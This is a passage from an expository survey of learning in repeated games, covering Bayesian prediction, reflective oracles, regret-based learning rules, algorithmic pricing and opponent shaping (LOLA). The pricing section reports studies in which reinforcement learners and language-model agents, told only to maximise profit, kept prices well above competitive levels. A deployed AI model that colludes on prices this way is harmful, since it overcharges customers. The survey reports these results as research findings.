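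In matching pennies, the twin wins whenever the other player loses, so a rational opponent might well behave like it. Norman calls such an opponent an evil genius. He shows that if players are impatient enough, the conflict between prediction and best response remains in matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, even under his weaker requirement. The conflict does not arise in the battle of the sexes or in coordination games in general. For strategies that always give every action some probability, it remains however patient the players are.

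Norman proves that if each player's strategy is approximately optimal and both players learn to predict the resulting play, they end up close to an approximate equilibrium. He then finds such strategies for games in which the players want to choose the same action. Each player believes that the other remembers at most a certain number of rounds, and spreads its prior evenly over all strategies within that limit. If the limit is high enough, there are nearly optimal strategies that guarantee the players will eventually match and keep matching afterwards. If each player chooses between two actions by flipping a fair coin, the chance of failing to match for ten rounds in a row is 1 in 1,024. The proof fails if the players know only that some memory limit exists, and not what it is.

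This result shows that Bayesian players can learn to coordinate, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. Nachbar gives an example in which they may not, using the same three strategies as before in a game where both players want the coins to match. Suppose one opens with heads and the other with tails, and each then copies the other's first move forever. They show opposite sides in every round. Each has seen both heads and tails, so each is certain that the other is tossing a coin. Both are best-responding to their beliefs, but they would have received the highest payoff in every round if they had agreed to show heads.

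## Consistent mutual prediction with reflective oracles

Nachbar's proof that no method can predict every opponent relies on an opponent that works out the forecast and does the opposite, as the mismatcher in matching pennies would like to do. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, consider two programs that play this game with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of each other's code. If each tried to predict the other by running its code, the first program would be running the second, which would be running the first, and so on forever, so neither would ever choose.

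A better method of prediction wouldn't help. The programs contain no randomness, so each one's choice is fixed. If both could compute the other's choice and best-respond to it, they would run into the earlier contradiction, since one of them always loses and would have won by switching. Giving both programs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program will ever stop, wouldn't help either. A program with this device can predict ordinary programs, but it can't in general predict another program that also has the device.

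Game theory avoids the contradiction by letting players mix. Fallenstein and colleagues put the randomness into the device that makes the predictions.

### What the oracle may answer

A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. A query consists of a program M, which returns either 0 or 1, and a fraction p between 0 and 1. It asks whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. M may toss coins and consult the oracle before it returns anything. The oracle must follow this rule:

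- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle answers yes.
- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, the oracle answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random with any probabilities.

Each answer is a separate random draw, even when a program repeats the same query.

The third case, in which the oracle may answer randomly, handles programs that do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. Suppose a program M asks the oracle whether M returns 1 with probability greater than one half, then returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Always answering yes would be wrong, because M would then always return 0, and always answering no would be wrong because M would always return 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, M returns 1 with probability exactly one half, which is when the rule permits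 a random answer. If the threshold is p = 0.4 instead, the only consistent oracle answers yes 60% of the time, and M returns 1 with probability 0.4.

A program can't defeat the oracle by asking more often. If it asks the same question 101 times and does the opposite of the majority answer, it still returns 1 half the time when each answer is a fair coin toss.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle follows the rule for all queries at once. Any table of answer probabilities determines how every program behaves, and this behaviour determines which answers the rule permits. They prove the result by showing that the rule permits at least one table given the behaviour that table produces. This takes the same kind of fixed-point theorem that game theorists use to prove that Nash equilibria exist, as Fallenstein (2014) explains in *Topological truth predicates*, an earlier version of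 the idea.

### Matching pennies with an oracle

To play matching pennies, each agent writes a comparison program and asks the oracle about it. Let winning be worth 1 and losing 0, and let u(heads) and u(tails) be the agent's expected payoffs from its two actions, given how the other agent behaves. The comparison program returns 1 with probability

(u(heads) − u(tails) + 1) / 2,

which is above one half exactly when heads is the better action. The agent asks whether this probability is greater than one half, and shows heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no.

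The comparison program has to run the other agent's program to find these payoffs. That program consists of a single query to the oracle, so it always finishes, and the programs don't run each other in an endless loop.

If the mismatcher shows heads with probability q, the matcher's expected payoff is q for heads and 1 − q for tails, so its comparison program returns 1 with probability q. If the matcher shows heads with probability m, the mismatcher's comparison program returns 1 with probability 1 − m. The oracle's answers must be consistent with both of these probabilities.

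| Matcher's probability of heads | Mismatcher's resulting choice | Matcher's resulting choice | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1/2 | Tails | Tails | No |
| Below 1/2 | Heads | Heads | No |
| Exactly 1/2 | Heads with probability 1/2 | Heads with probability 1/2 | Yes |

In the last row, the rule lets the oracle give the mismatcher any mixture of answers. But if the mismatcher showed heads with any probability other than one half, the matcher would have a strictly better action and would stop mixing. Both agents must therefore show heads with probability one half, as in the Nash equilibrium.

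Fallenstein and colleagues prove that this holds in general. When agents of this kind play a game once, their action probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle follows its rule on their queries. With more than two actions, an agent compares the first two, then the better one with the third, and so on. The result also resolves the earlier puzzle of why an indifferent agent would randomize with exactly the right probabilities. When its actions are equally good, the agent accepts any answer from the oracle, and the oracle supplies the probabilities that keep the other agent indifferent too.

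### A class that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues extended the use of reflective oracles from single games to learning. Their oracle queries include a history of play, so an agent can ask how likely a program is to choose heads after the rounds so far. Wyeth and colleagues later gave a fuller treatment, with more complete proofs.

Both papers fix one reflective oracle and consider every strategy that a program with access to it can carry out. This class includes every strategy an ordinary program can carry out, such as tit-for-tat and every version of grim trigger, as well as some that no ordinary program can.

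Some programs never return an action, and no procedure can remove all of them from a list of programs. The oracle still answers queries about them, as if the missing probability belonged to one action or another. Every program therefore counts as a strategy, and a player can spread its prior over the whole list, for example by giving the first program a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on.

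To solve the grain of truth problem, the class must also contain the best responses to such priors. To make the forecast it needs first, a player can use the oracle to find the probability of any program's next action by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. If the true probability is 0.7, four queries to the oracle show that it is above 0.5, below 0.75, above 0.625 and above 0.6875, which leaves a range 1/16 wide. The player then averages over the list, using the prior's weights, to get a forecast as precise as it wants. With discounting, payoffs in the distant future hardly matter, so the player can also calculate the value of each action to any precision.

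The difficulty is choosing between actions of equal value. An ordinary program can calculate two values to a million decimal places without finding out whether they are exactly equal, so a program that waited until it knew which action was better might never act. The player instead asks the oracle about a comparison program like the one in matching pennies. If one action is better, the oracle's answer identifies it. If they are equally good, the answer may be random, but either action is a best response.

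The whole procedure is a program that consults the oracle, so it belongs to the class of programs the player is predicting. In Nachbar's examples, players could predict opponents who remembered only one round, but needed a longer memory to exploit their predictions. With the oracle, a player can use its predictions without leaving the class.

### Learning in a known game

Wyeth and colleagues show that players who use this class meet the grain-of-truth condition of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem in any repeated game whose payoffs a program can compute. So if each player gives positive weight to every strategy in the class and plays a best response, their play approaches an equilibrium of the repeated game. Leike and colleagues said in 2016 that this follows from Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, but Wyeth and colleagues point out that the earlier paper didn't prove it.

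In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up choosing heads or tails with nearly equal probability. They approach this Nash equilibrium only as they learn about each other. Wyeth and colleagues see no convincing reason for a Bayesian player to begin by playing its part in any Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, someone who has often seen an opponent choose rock might sensibly choose paper.

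### Which assumptions the construction drops

Nachbar's theorem seems to rule this out, since it implies that players can't both learn to predict every conventional opponent and have a conventional best response. Wyeth and colleagues' class satisfies most of his assumptions about the conventional set, such as that it contains the strategies one gets by renaming actions. It fails only the assumption they call purity, which requires that for every strategy that randomises, the set contains a deterministic one that always picks an action the original might have picked.

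The counterexample is a strategy that, in round t, queries the oracle for the action that program t on the list is more likely to choose after the history so far, and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is some program t on the list, so the counterexample is certain to differ from it in round t. Therefore, no deterministic strategy in the class can choose, in every round, an action that the counterexample might have chosen.

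Nachbar's argument relied on the set containing a deterministic best response, which another conventional strategy could predict and beat. With a reflective oracle, the class may contain a best response only in randomised form. Leike and colleagues note that deterministic optimal strategies always exist, but a program with the oracle typically can't carry them out, because it would have to settle exact ties without randomising.

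Foster and Young's theorem fails to apply for a different reason. It draws random changes to the payoffs from a continuous distribution, which has probability zero of producing payoffs that a program can compute, the only kind Wyeth and colleagues allow. They add that the oracle's treatment of programs that never return an action influences the players' forecasts enough to make two actions exactly equal in value. Foster and Young's result therefore still holds for the payoffs it describes, and convergence in matching pennies depends on a degree of fine-tuning that real forecasts are unlikely to have.

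### Learning in an unknown game

So far, the players have known the rules of the game. Leike and colleagues also consider players who don't, and who may not even know that other players exist. Each player sees only its own actions, observations and payoffs, and its prior covers every environment that a program with access to the oracle could simulate.

In this setting, Bayes-optimal players can fail even though their priors contain a grain of truth. Leike and colleagues give an example in matching pennies, again with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails forever, while the mismatcher always shows heads. The matcher wins two thirds of the rounds and the mismatcher one third. Either could win every round by changing its strategy, but each player's prior gives high probability to getting 0 forever if it ever departs from its sequence.

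Suppose the mismatcher gives the trap a probability of 0.9. Staying on its sequence is worth about 1/3 a round if it is patient, while leaving is worth at most 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so it stays. As long as it stays, the trap hypothesis predicts its observations as well as the truth does, so the hypothesis's probability never falls. A player that knew the game could not hold this belief, because it would know that tossing a coin wins half the time on average, whatever the opponent does.

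Thompson sampling gets out of such false traps by making the player explore. The player draws a hypothesis about its environment at random, with probability equal to its current belief in that hypothesis. It acts for a while as if the hypothesis were certain, updates its beliefs on what it saw, and then draws again. In the example, about one draw in ten would pick a hypothesis without the trap. The mismatcher would then leave its sequence and soon win a round, which would be impossible if the trap hypothesis were true.

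The player has to follow each hypothesis long enough to carry out the plans based on it. Leike and colleagues make each stretch last until the payoffs beyond it are a small fraction of all discounted future payoffs, and they shrink this fraction over time. At γ = 0.6, a stretch lasts five rounds if the fraction is 10% and ten rounds if it is 1%.

Their main theorem is that if all players use Thompson sampling over this class, the probability that each is playing within epsilon of a best response approaches 1. This holds for every epsilon above 0 and every game that a program can simulate, including games that never repeat. The proof uses the asymptotic optimality of Thompson sampling, meaning that the expected gap between what the player earns from now on and the most it could earn shrinks to zero. Thompson sampling is also in the class if the prior's weights add up to 1 and a program can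 compute them to any precision.

However, being optimal "from now on" doesn't rule out earlier mistakes that permanently lower an agent's payoff. A Thompson sampler in the prisoner's dilemma may meet an opponent playing grim trigger, sample the hypothesis that the opponent always cooperates, and defect. With the payoffs used earlier and γ = 0.6, cooperating forever would have been worth 7.5. After the defection, the agent's best option is to defect forever, which is worth only 2.5 but counts as optimal. The theorem also gives no guarantee about situations that never arise. Leike and colleagues consider this unavoidable, because players can't learn about parts of a game they never visit.

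### What limit-computability promises

No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle. If one could, a program could calculate the exact probability that the oracle answers yes when asked whether this program returns 1, then return 0 if that probability was above one half and 1 otherwise. The program's output would be fixed, so the oracle would have to answer yes or no with certainty, and either answer would be wrong. Consulting the oracle doesn't cause this problem, because a program receives only random answers, not the exact probability behind them.

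Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that an ordinary program can produce an endless series of guesses that converge to the oracle's answer to any query. At stage k, their program has a table of answers to the first k queries, with each probability rounded to a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. It runs the programs in those queries for k steps and checks whether the table already breaks the oracle's rule. If not, it tries to extend the table to one more query with finer probabilities. If no extension passes the check, it goes back and changes an earlier table. Each stage has only finitely many possible tables, so the program returns to any given stage only finitely often, and its answers converge.

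The players' strategies are limit-computable too, but this guarantees little in practice because there is no general way to tell how close the current guess is. Even a halting oracle is limit-computable, since one can guess that a program will never stop, run it, and change the guess if it stops. That guess may still change after a million stages. An agent that has to move by a deadline must act on its current guess, and the convergence theorems don't cover such an agent.

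Checking every possible table would also be infeasible. At stage 10, each of ten queries has 1,025 possible probabilities, giving about 10³⁰ tables, although the program need not check them all. Leike and colleagues call their solution purely theoretical but think it may lead to practical methods. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, is more doubtful that theories of such idealised learners can directly explain how to reason with limited computing power, since an agent with unlimited computation has no reason to save effort or use a calculator.

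### One oracle for everyone

There are many reflective oracles, and the theorems assume that all players use the same one. In the stag hunt, with payoffs divided by 4 to keep them between 0 and 1, a hunter who goes for the stag expects (4q + 1 − q)/4 = (1 + 3q)/4, where q is the probability that the other hunter joins. A hunter who goes for the hare gets 3/4. Under one consistent oracle, both hunters go for the stag. Under another, both go for the hare, and under a third, each goes for the stag with probability 2/3.

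If the first hunter consults the stag oracle and the second consults the hare oracle, the first goes for the stag alone and gets 1. Each oracle follows its rule perfectly, but only when it describes agents that consult it. Using different oracles would not matter in a single game of matching pennies, because every reflective oracle leads to the game's only equilibrium.

Sharing an oracle therefore settles in advance which equilibrium the agents play in every game they might meet, so they don't have to solve the coordination problem that Aumann and Schelling described. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs has a reflective oracle that produces it, so the rule itself doesn't narrow the choice. When a reader asked about games with several equilibria, Fallenstein agreed that the question "gets outsourced to the oracle".

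Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify, but suggest that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind. AI agents built to the same design might be another case. If they all ran the same search for an oracle, with the same list of queries and the same way of choosing between tables, their guesses would approach the same oracle. But the designers would then have coordinated the agents, and agents from another developer might use a different list. Meulemans and colleagues use another device, the reflective universal inductor, to secure a grain of truth.

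Whichever oracle a player uses, it can still learn to predict opponents that don't consult one, because the class of strategies it considers includes every strategy that an ordinary program can carry out. This doesn't extend to two players who rely on different oracles, because each one's strategy may lie outside the class that the other considers.

One could also add a little noise to the oracle's answers and keep only oracles that remain consistent as the noise shrinks to zero, as Taylor and other workshop participants (2015) suggest in *mirix stanford report*. This corresponds to trembling-hand perfection, a stricter form of Nash equilibrium in which each agent's strategy must still be best if others occasionally make mistakes. Suppose two agents get 1 each if both choose A and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B is a Nash equilibrium, since neither can gain by changing alone, but the restriction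 rules it out because any chance that the other chooses A makes A better. In the stag hunt, however, the restriction keeps both the stag and the hare equilibria, because a small chance of a mistake doesn't make either hunter want to switch.

Fallenstein and colleagues' agents defect in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma whichever oracle they use, even against an exact copy. Each agent compares its actions while treating the other's behaviour as fixed, so defecting is always better. Fallenstein accepted this consequence but did not recommend it. Wyeth suggested that agents that learn from their own actions might use a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle when playing against copies of themselves, but had not yet studied how it would work.

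## Learning from results without predicting opponents

Nobody can build the reflective oracle that lets agents predict one another, so a practical agent needs a less demanding method. It can respond to what has happened so far, without modeling how the others reason. *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (Talebi, 2013) sorts such rules by the information they use. An uncoupled rule uses the player's own payoff table and everyone's past actions, but not the other players' payoffs. A completely uncoupled rule uses only the player's own past actions and payoffs, so the player need not know that the others exist.

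### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, each player uses the frequencies of the other player's past moves as a forecast and plays a best response to that forecast. Suppose both players of matching pennies open with heads, and a player who is indifferent repeats its last move. In round 2, each has seen only heads, so the matcher plays heads and the mismatcher plays tails. In round 3, the matcher has seen one of each and stays with heads, while the mismatcher stays with tails. By round 4, the matcher has seen two tails and one head, so it switches to tails. Both players continue to repeat a move for several rounds before switching.

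| Rounds | Matcher | Mismatcher | Winner | Matcher's share of heads so far | Mismatcher's share of heads so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Heads | Matcher | 100% | 100% |
| 2–3 | Heads | Tails | Mismatcher | 100% | 33% |
| 4–7 | Tails | Tails | Matcher | 43% | 14% |
| 8–13 | Tails | Heads | Mismatcher | 23% | 54% |
| 14–21 | Heads | Heads | Matcher | 52% | 71% |
| 22–31 | Heads | Tails | Mismatcher | 68% | 48% |

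From the third run on, each run is two rounds longer than the one before. After 10,000 rounds, a run lasts about 200 rounds, or 2% of the record, so both shares of heads stay within about one percentage point of a half. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies approach equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that they may never settle in other games.

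The forecasts don't become accurate even in matching pennies. In rounds 22 to 31, the matcher's forecast of heads falls from 71% to 50%, but the mismatcher shows tails every time. An opponent that kept the same counts could work out the matcher's next move and win every round.

### Regret

Regret compares what a player earned with what a fixed action would have earned against the same moves by the others. If the player chose a_t in round t and the others chose b_t, its regret for not always playing k is

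R(k) = Σ_t [u(k, b_t) − u(a_t, b_t)],

and its overall regret is the largest of these numbers. In the 31 rounds above, the matcher wins 13 and loses 18, for a total of −5. Always showing tails would have earned 1, so its regret is 6, or 0.19 a round.

A rule has vanishing regret if its regret per round falls to zero or below in the long run. Only a rule that randomises can guarantee this in matching pennies. An opponent could compute a deterministic rule's next move and beat it every round, while at least one of the two fixed actions would have at least broken even, so the rule's regret would be at least 1 per round.

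Internal regret looks separately at the rounds in which the player chose a particular action j, and asks what it would have gained by playing k in all of them:

R(j, k) = Σ_{t: a_t = j} [u(k, b_t) − u(j, b_t)].

Swap regret is the total gain from replacing each action with its best alternative. With a fixed number of actions, swap regret per round goes to zero if and only if internal regret per round does.

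Regret matching, a rule by the economists Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, turns these numbers into probabilities. After T rounds, a player whose last action was j switches to each other action k with probability

max(R(j, k), 0) / (μT),

and otherwise repeats j. The constant μ is large enough that some chance of repeating always remains. In the example, the matcher last played heads. It lost a net 3 over its 21 rounds of heads and would have won a net 3 with tails, so its internal regret is 6. With μ = 3, it would switch to tails in round 32 with probability 6/(3 × 31), or about 6%.

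If every player uses regret matching, the record of their joint play approaches the set of correlated equilibria with probability 1. Talebi gives the same result for any rules that make internal regret vanish. This is because, if a mediator picked a past round at random and told each player its own action in that round, a player with no internal regret could not gain by switching from any action it was told to play to another. Correlated equilibrium requires exactly this. The result concerns only the long-run record, and in Talebi's simulations of matching pennies, play over windows of 200 rounds remained quite unstable.

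Vanishing ordinary regret guarantees only a weaker result, coarse correlated equilibrium. In this equilibrium, a player can't gain by committing to one fixed action before hearing the mediator's instruction, but might gain by disobeying after hearing it. Suppose two players of rock-paper-scissors never tie, and the six decisive results occur equally often. Each player averages 0, as it would with any fixed action, so neither has any ordinary regret. But in the rounds where a player chose rock, the opponent played paper and scissors equally often, so choosing scissors would have earned 0.5 on average instead of 0. Garrido-Merchán warns that researchers often say self-play between learners with vanishing ordinary regret reaches correlated equilibrium, when only the coarse version is guaranteed. If each player has two actions, the two equilibria are the same, because always playing one action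 changes only the rounds in which the player chose the other.

### Why no standard rule always reaches Nash equilibrium

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* that no uncoupled rule for smoothly adjusting mixed strategies over time reaches Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games with a single equilibrium. In the rules they considered, each player's adjustment depends only on everyone's current mixed strategies and the player's own payoffs. The proof also covers rules under which players don't try to raise their payoffs.

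One of their examples has three players in a circle, each choosing heads or tails and wanting to mismatch the next. In the only equilibrium, all three choose by tossing a fair coin. Suppose player 3's payoff rises slightly for one of its two ways of mismatching player 1. In the new equilibrium, player 1 shows heads with probability 0.51, say, and the others still toss fair coins. A rule that reaches this equilibrium must then keep player 1's probability at 0.51. But player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, and its rule can't depend on player 3's payoffs. The rule must therefore also keep player 1 at 0.51 in the original game, where it ought to move back to 0.5.

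The same argument applies to each player, so no player's error corrects itself directly. In the matrix that describes how small errors evolve, the diagonal entries give the effect of each player's error on that player's own adjustment, and all of them are 0. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, so they can't all have negative real parts. This kind of stability requires that they all do, so some small errors grow.

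Aumann and Brandenburger showed that rational players who know their own payoffs and one another's actions are in equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell observe that an uncoupled rule uses the same information but can't guarantee that players reach equilibrium. Their result doesn't apply to some families of games, including two-player zero-sum games, where each player can work out the other's payoffs from their own.

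### Memory, chance and anticipation

Random search and a longer memory can bring players to or near a Nash equilibrium. In Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, each player remembers two rounds. A player repeats its action if everyone played the same actions in both rounds and its own action was a best response. Otherwise, it chooses at random. If the game has an equilibrium in which each player uses a single action, the players eventually reach one and stay there. With a longer but finite memory, a similar rule brings the frequencies of play close to a mixed equilibrium.

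This search does not favor good equilibria. Two hunters who happen to choose the hare twice in a row will choose it forever, although both would earn more if they both chose the stag. The search can also be very long. Suppose ten players have two actions each and only one combination is an equilibrium. When all ten choose at random, the chance that they play this combination twice in a row is 1 in 4¹⁰, or about one in a million.

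Another approach, called higher-order dynamics, keeps the smooth adjustment but gives each learner extra internal variables, such as a running average of past payoffs. By comparing current payoffs with this average, a learner can estimate how payoffs are changing and respond to the ones it expects soon, without knowing anyone else's payoffs.

Matching pennies shows how this helps. Let u and v be the amounts by which the matcher's and mismatcher's probabilities of heads exceed one half. If each player moves towards its currently better action, then in suitable units u changes at rate v and v changes at rate −u, so the pair (u, v) circles the equilibrium. Suppose the matcher instead reacts to the value v will have a short time γ later, which is about v − γu. Then u changes at rate v − γu, and the extra term −γu pulls u back towards 0, providing the self-correction missing from the three-player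 example.

Toonsi and Shamma (2023), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, studied equilibria that are isolated and give every action positive probability. For games built from pairwise interactions, they proved that each such equilibrium has a higher-order rule that converges to it if play starts close enough. The same rule converges in games with slightly different payoffs. But for every rule of the type they studied, there is a game with a single equilibrium that the rule does not reach.

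Toonsi and Shamma (2026), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, extended the positive result to general finite games and to learners that see only their own realised payoffs. They also constructed pairs of games in which any higher-order rule that is stable around one game's mixed equilibrium is unstable around the other's. Someone therefore has to fit the rule to the game, which brings back some of the coordination that uncoupled learning was supposed to avoid. Some mixed equilibria, including the one in a simple coordination game, require learners whose internal variables are unstable. Toonsi and Shamma consider such learners unsuitable as a model of learning.

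Any uncoupled rule that reaches a Nash equilibrium may take a very long time to do so. Each player initially knows only its own payoffs, and the others can learn about them only from its actions, which carry little information per round. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (Babichenko and Rubinstein, 2016) uses this to bound the speed of every uncoupled rule, including randomised ones. With n players and two actions each, the number of rounds needed to reach even an approximate Nash equilibrium grows exponentially with n in the worst case. With two players, it grows at least as fast as some power of the number of actions. Exact correlated equilibria are easier to find, because the information players must exchange grows only polynomially with n.

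### Pricing programs

Independent reinforcement learners are usually completely uncoupled, and researchers have studied them most closely in simulated markets. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let two programs set prices repeatedly for similar products. Each chose from 15 prices and remembered both firms' last prices, which gave 225 possible situations. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run value of charging price a in situation s. After earning profit π and arriving in situation s′, a program updated one estimate:

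Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)Q(s, a) + α[π + δ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′)].

The learning rate α was 0.15 and the discount factor δ was 0.95. The programs sometimes tried random prices, but less often over time. Production cost 1 per unit. In the one-shot Nash equilibrium, each firm would charge 1.47 and earn 0.22 a period, while a monopolist owning both would charge 1.92 and earn 0.34 from each.

After hundreds of thousands of periods, the programs usually settled between these two prices, without communicating or being instructed to collude. When the experimenters forced one to cut its price for a period, the other cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to the old level. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish undercutting, as in grim trigger, but only temporarily.

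Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, reproduced the high prices and the response to a price cut in 1,024 pairs of programs, but dispute that the response is a punishment for undercutting. Prices averaged 67% of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. After switching off learning, they found that forcing one program to raise its price set off the same fall and recovery as forcing it to cut. In 914 pairs, play returned to the same price or cycle of prices from all 225 situations, so a return to high prices is not evidence of punishment.

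They also calculated each program's best response to its partner. A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as the punishment account predicts. But the best plan for departing from the usual prices would have raised a program's profit by 17.5% on average. The programs never found these plans because they had stopped experimenting. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different training runs, the price index fell from 67% to 13%, because high prices depended on two strategies that had developed together.

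This is good evidence against deterrence in the original setting, but not for every learning program. In five pairs trained until their strategies were stable, as in the original study, the gain from the best plan was smaller, at 10.4%. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that more advanced algorithms learned collusive strategies much faster than Q-learning, and that in some runs these strategies were best responses to each other.

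Language models need far less time to reach high prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had models set prices for 300 periods in a similar market, with plain instructions to maximise long-term profit. The models quickly reached prices above the one-shot equilibrium, and a later version of the study found the same with GPT-5.2. Small changes in wording affected the results, with higher prices when the instructions repeated the goal of long-term profit than when they mentioned that lower prices could increase sales. When the experimenters replaced a model's earlier reasoning with text about avoiding price wars, it set higher prices. Expectations about rivals therefore affected the models' choices, so they were not learning from results alone.

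Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, compared both kinds of agent in a harsher market, where the cheaper firm gets every customer. In any correlated equilibrium of this game, each firm earns at most the margin on one price step, so two learners with vanishing swap regret must end up with prices near cost. Vanishing ordinary regret does not rule out higher prices. Most of the standard learning algorithms they tested reached low prices. Pairs that could calculate what every price would have earned did so within 10,000 periods, while pairs that learned only from their own profits, including reinforcement learners, took a median of 600,000. But two copies of UCB, an algorithm that favours prices whose value is still uncertain, kept prices near the maximum.

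For language models, the outcome depended heavily on the information they were given. Models that set a price every period and saw the full history, including the rival's prices, kept prices high against copies of themselves, and customers got 15% of the total gains from trade. Models that saw summaries of their own results, and set probabilities over prices for 25 or 50 periods at a time, competed prices down until customers got 95%. Bichler and colleagues then changed these features one at a time in a separate, less competitive market. Hiding the rival's prices or summarising the history each roughly halved the price index, while asking for probabilities instead of a price made little difference.

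Language models also did well against slow learners. Over 2,000 periods, models that saw only their own results earned 71–72% of total profit against four standard algorithms, mostly by undercutting them while they were still experimenting. This advantage is temporary and depends on the opponent. In a 300-period game, an algorithm that used the rival's prices to evaluate every option earned 71% of the profit against a language model. Differences between agents can also make high prices harder to sustain. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that the less patient of two agents has more reason to undercut.

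### What low regret guarantees

A player with vanishing regret earns at least its minimax guarantee in the long run. In the version of matching pennies where matching on heads wins 2, the matcher can secure an average of 0.2 a round by mixing heads and tails in the right proportions. Against any sequence of the mismatcher's moves, at least one of always showing heads and always showing tails would have earned 0.2 a round or more. A matcher with vanishing regret therefore averages at least 0.2 a round in the long run, without knowing the mismatcher's payoffs or calculating an equilibrium. Some rules, such as Exp3, achieve this using only the payoffs the player has received.

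The same property rules out lasting cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Whenever a player cooperates, it would have earned 1 or 2 more by defecting against the same move. Its regret can vanish only if it defects in almost every round, so two such players each earn about 1 per round instead of the 3 they would get by cooperating.

Regret is calculated with the other player's past moves held fixed, even when they were responses to the player's own. A player that defects for 100 rounds against tit-for-tat earns 5 + 99 = 104, because tit-for-tat cooperates once and then defects 99 times. Always cooperating against those same moves would have earned only 3, so the player has no regret. But if the player had cooperated throughout, tit-for-tat would have cooperated too, and the player would have earned 300.

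## Influencing how other agents learn

The player that earned 104 instead of 300 treated tit-for-tat's moves as if they had nothing to do with its own. This mistake can reduce the player's earnings even more when its partner learns, because the partner learns from what it earns, which depends partly on the player. Opponent shaping means choosing actions, or changes to one's own policy, for their effect on how other agents learn. Researchers say "opponent" even when both sides could gain.

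### Teaching a learner the wrong game

*Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games* (Schipper, 2015) shows how a player can exploit an uncoupled learner, which doesn't know the other player's payoffs.

| Row agent ↓ / Column agent → | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| **Bottom** | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

Top is better for the row agent whatever the column agent does, and right is the best response to top, so the only equilibrium gives each agent 13. In a second game, bottom gives the row agent 17 against left and 14 against right, instead of 15 and 9, and all other payoffs are the same. The row agent now prefers bottom, and the column agent's best response is left. An uncoupled column agent can tell the two games apart only by how the row agent plays. If the row agent plays the first game as if it were the second, the column agent settles on left. The row agent then gets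 15 instead of 13, and the column agent gets 7 instead of 13.

Schipper calls this strategic teaching. Suppose both players use uncoupled rules that reach an equilibrium in every two-player game that has a pure-strategy equilibrium. He proves that, averaged over all these games, either player could earn more by teaching. A teacher can secure on average at least the Stackelberg leader payoff, which is what a player gets by committing to an action first and letting the other best-respond. The result also covers rules that lead only to correlated equilibrium. So even if a learning rule always leads its users to equilibrium, one of them may gain by switching to another rule.

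The problem disappears in some games, such as those in which one outcome is best for both players, because there is no better outcome to teach the other player. But some people teach when it raises their earnings. Schipper describes an experiment in which people chose production quantities against a computer that best-responded to their last choice. In equilibrium, each side produces 36 units and earns 1,296. A person who always produces 54 teaches the computer to produce 27, and earns 1,458. One participant found a repeating cycle of four quantities that earned even more.

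### Looking one learning step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, built this kind of influence into a learning rule, known as LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of two agents' policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected discounted payoffs. A naive learner treats the other agent as fixed and changes θ₁ in the direction that raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂) fastest. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise its payoff after the other agent has taken one naive learning step:

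V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂).

Here ∇₂ gives the slope with respect to each of agent 2's parameters, and η is the size of the step. If the step is small, this payoff is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂).

The LOLA agent differentiates this with respect to its own parameters. It takes into account that Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, but treats ∇₂V₁ in the second term as a constant. With a step size of δ for its own learning, the update is

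θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ[∇₁V₁ + η(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂].

The first term in the brackets is the naive update. The extra term combines how much agent 1 would gain from changes in agent 2's policy (∇₂V₁) with how agent 1's policy affects agent 2's own update (∇₁∇₂V₂). It pushes agent 1 towards policies that make it rewarding for agent 2 to learn behaviour that benefits agent 1.

A repeated prisoner's dilemma with one parameter per agent shows the effect. Agent 2 cooperates with probability q in every round. Agent 1 copies agent 2's last move with probability r and otherwise defects. With the payoffs used earlier, their long-run averages per round are

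V₁ = 1 + 4q − rq − rq² and V₂ = 1 − q + 4rq − rq².

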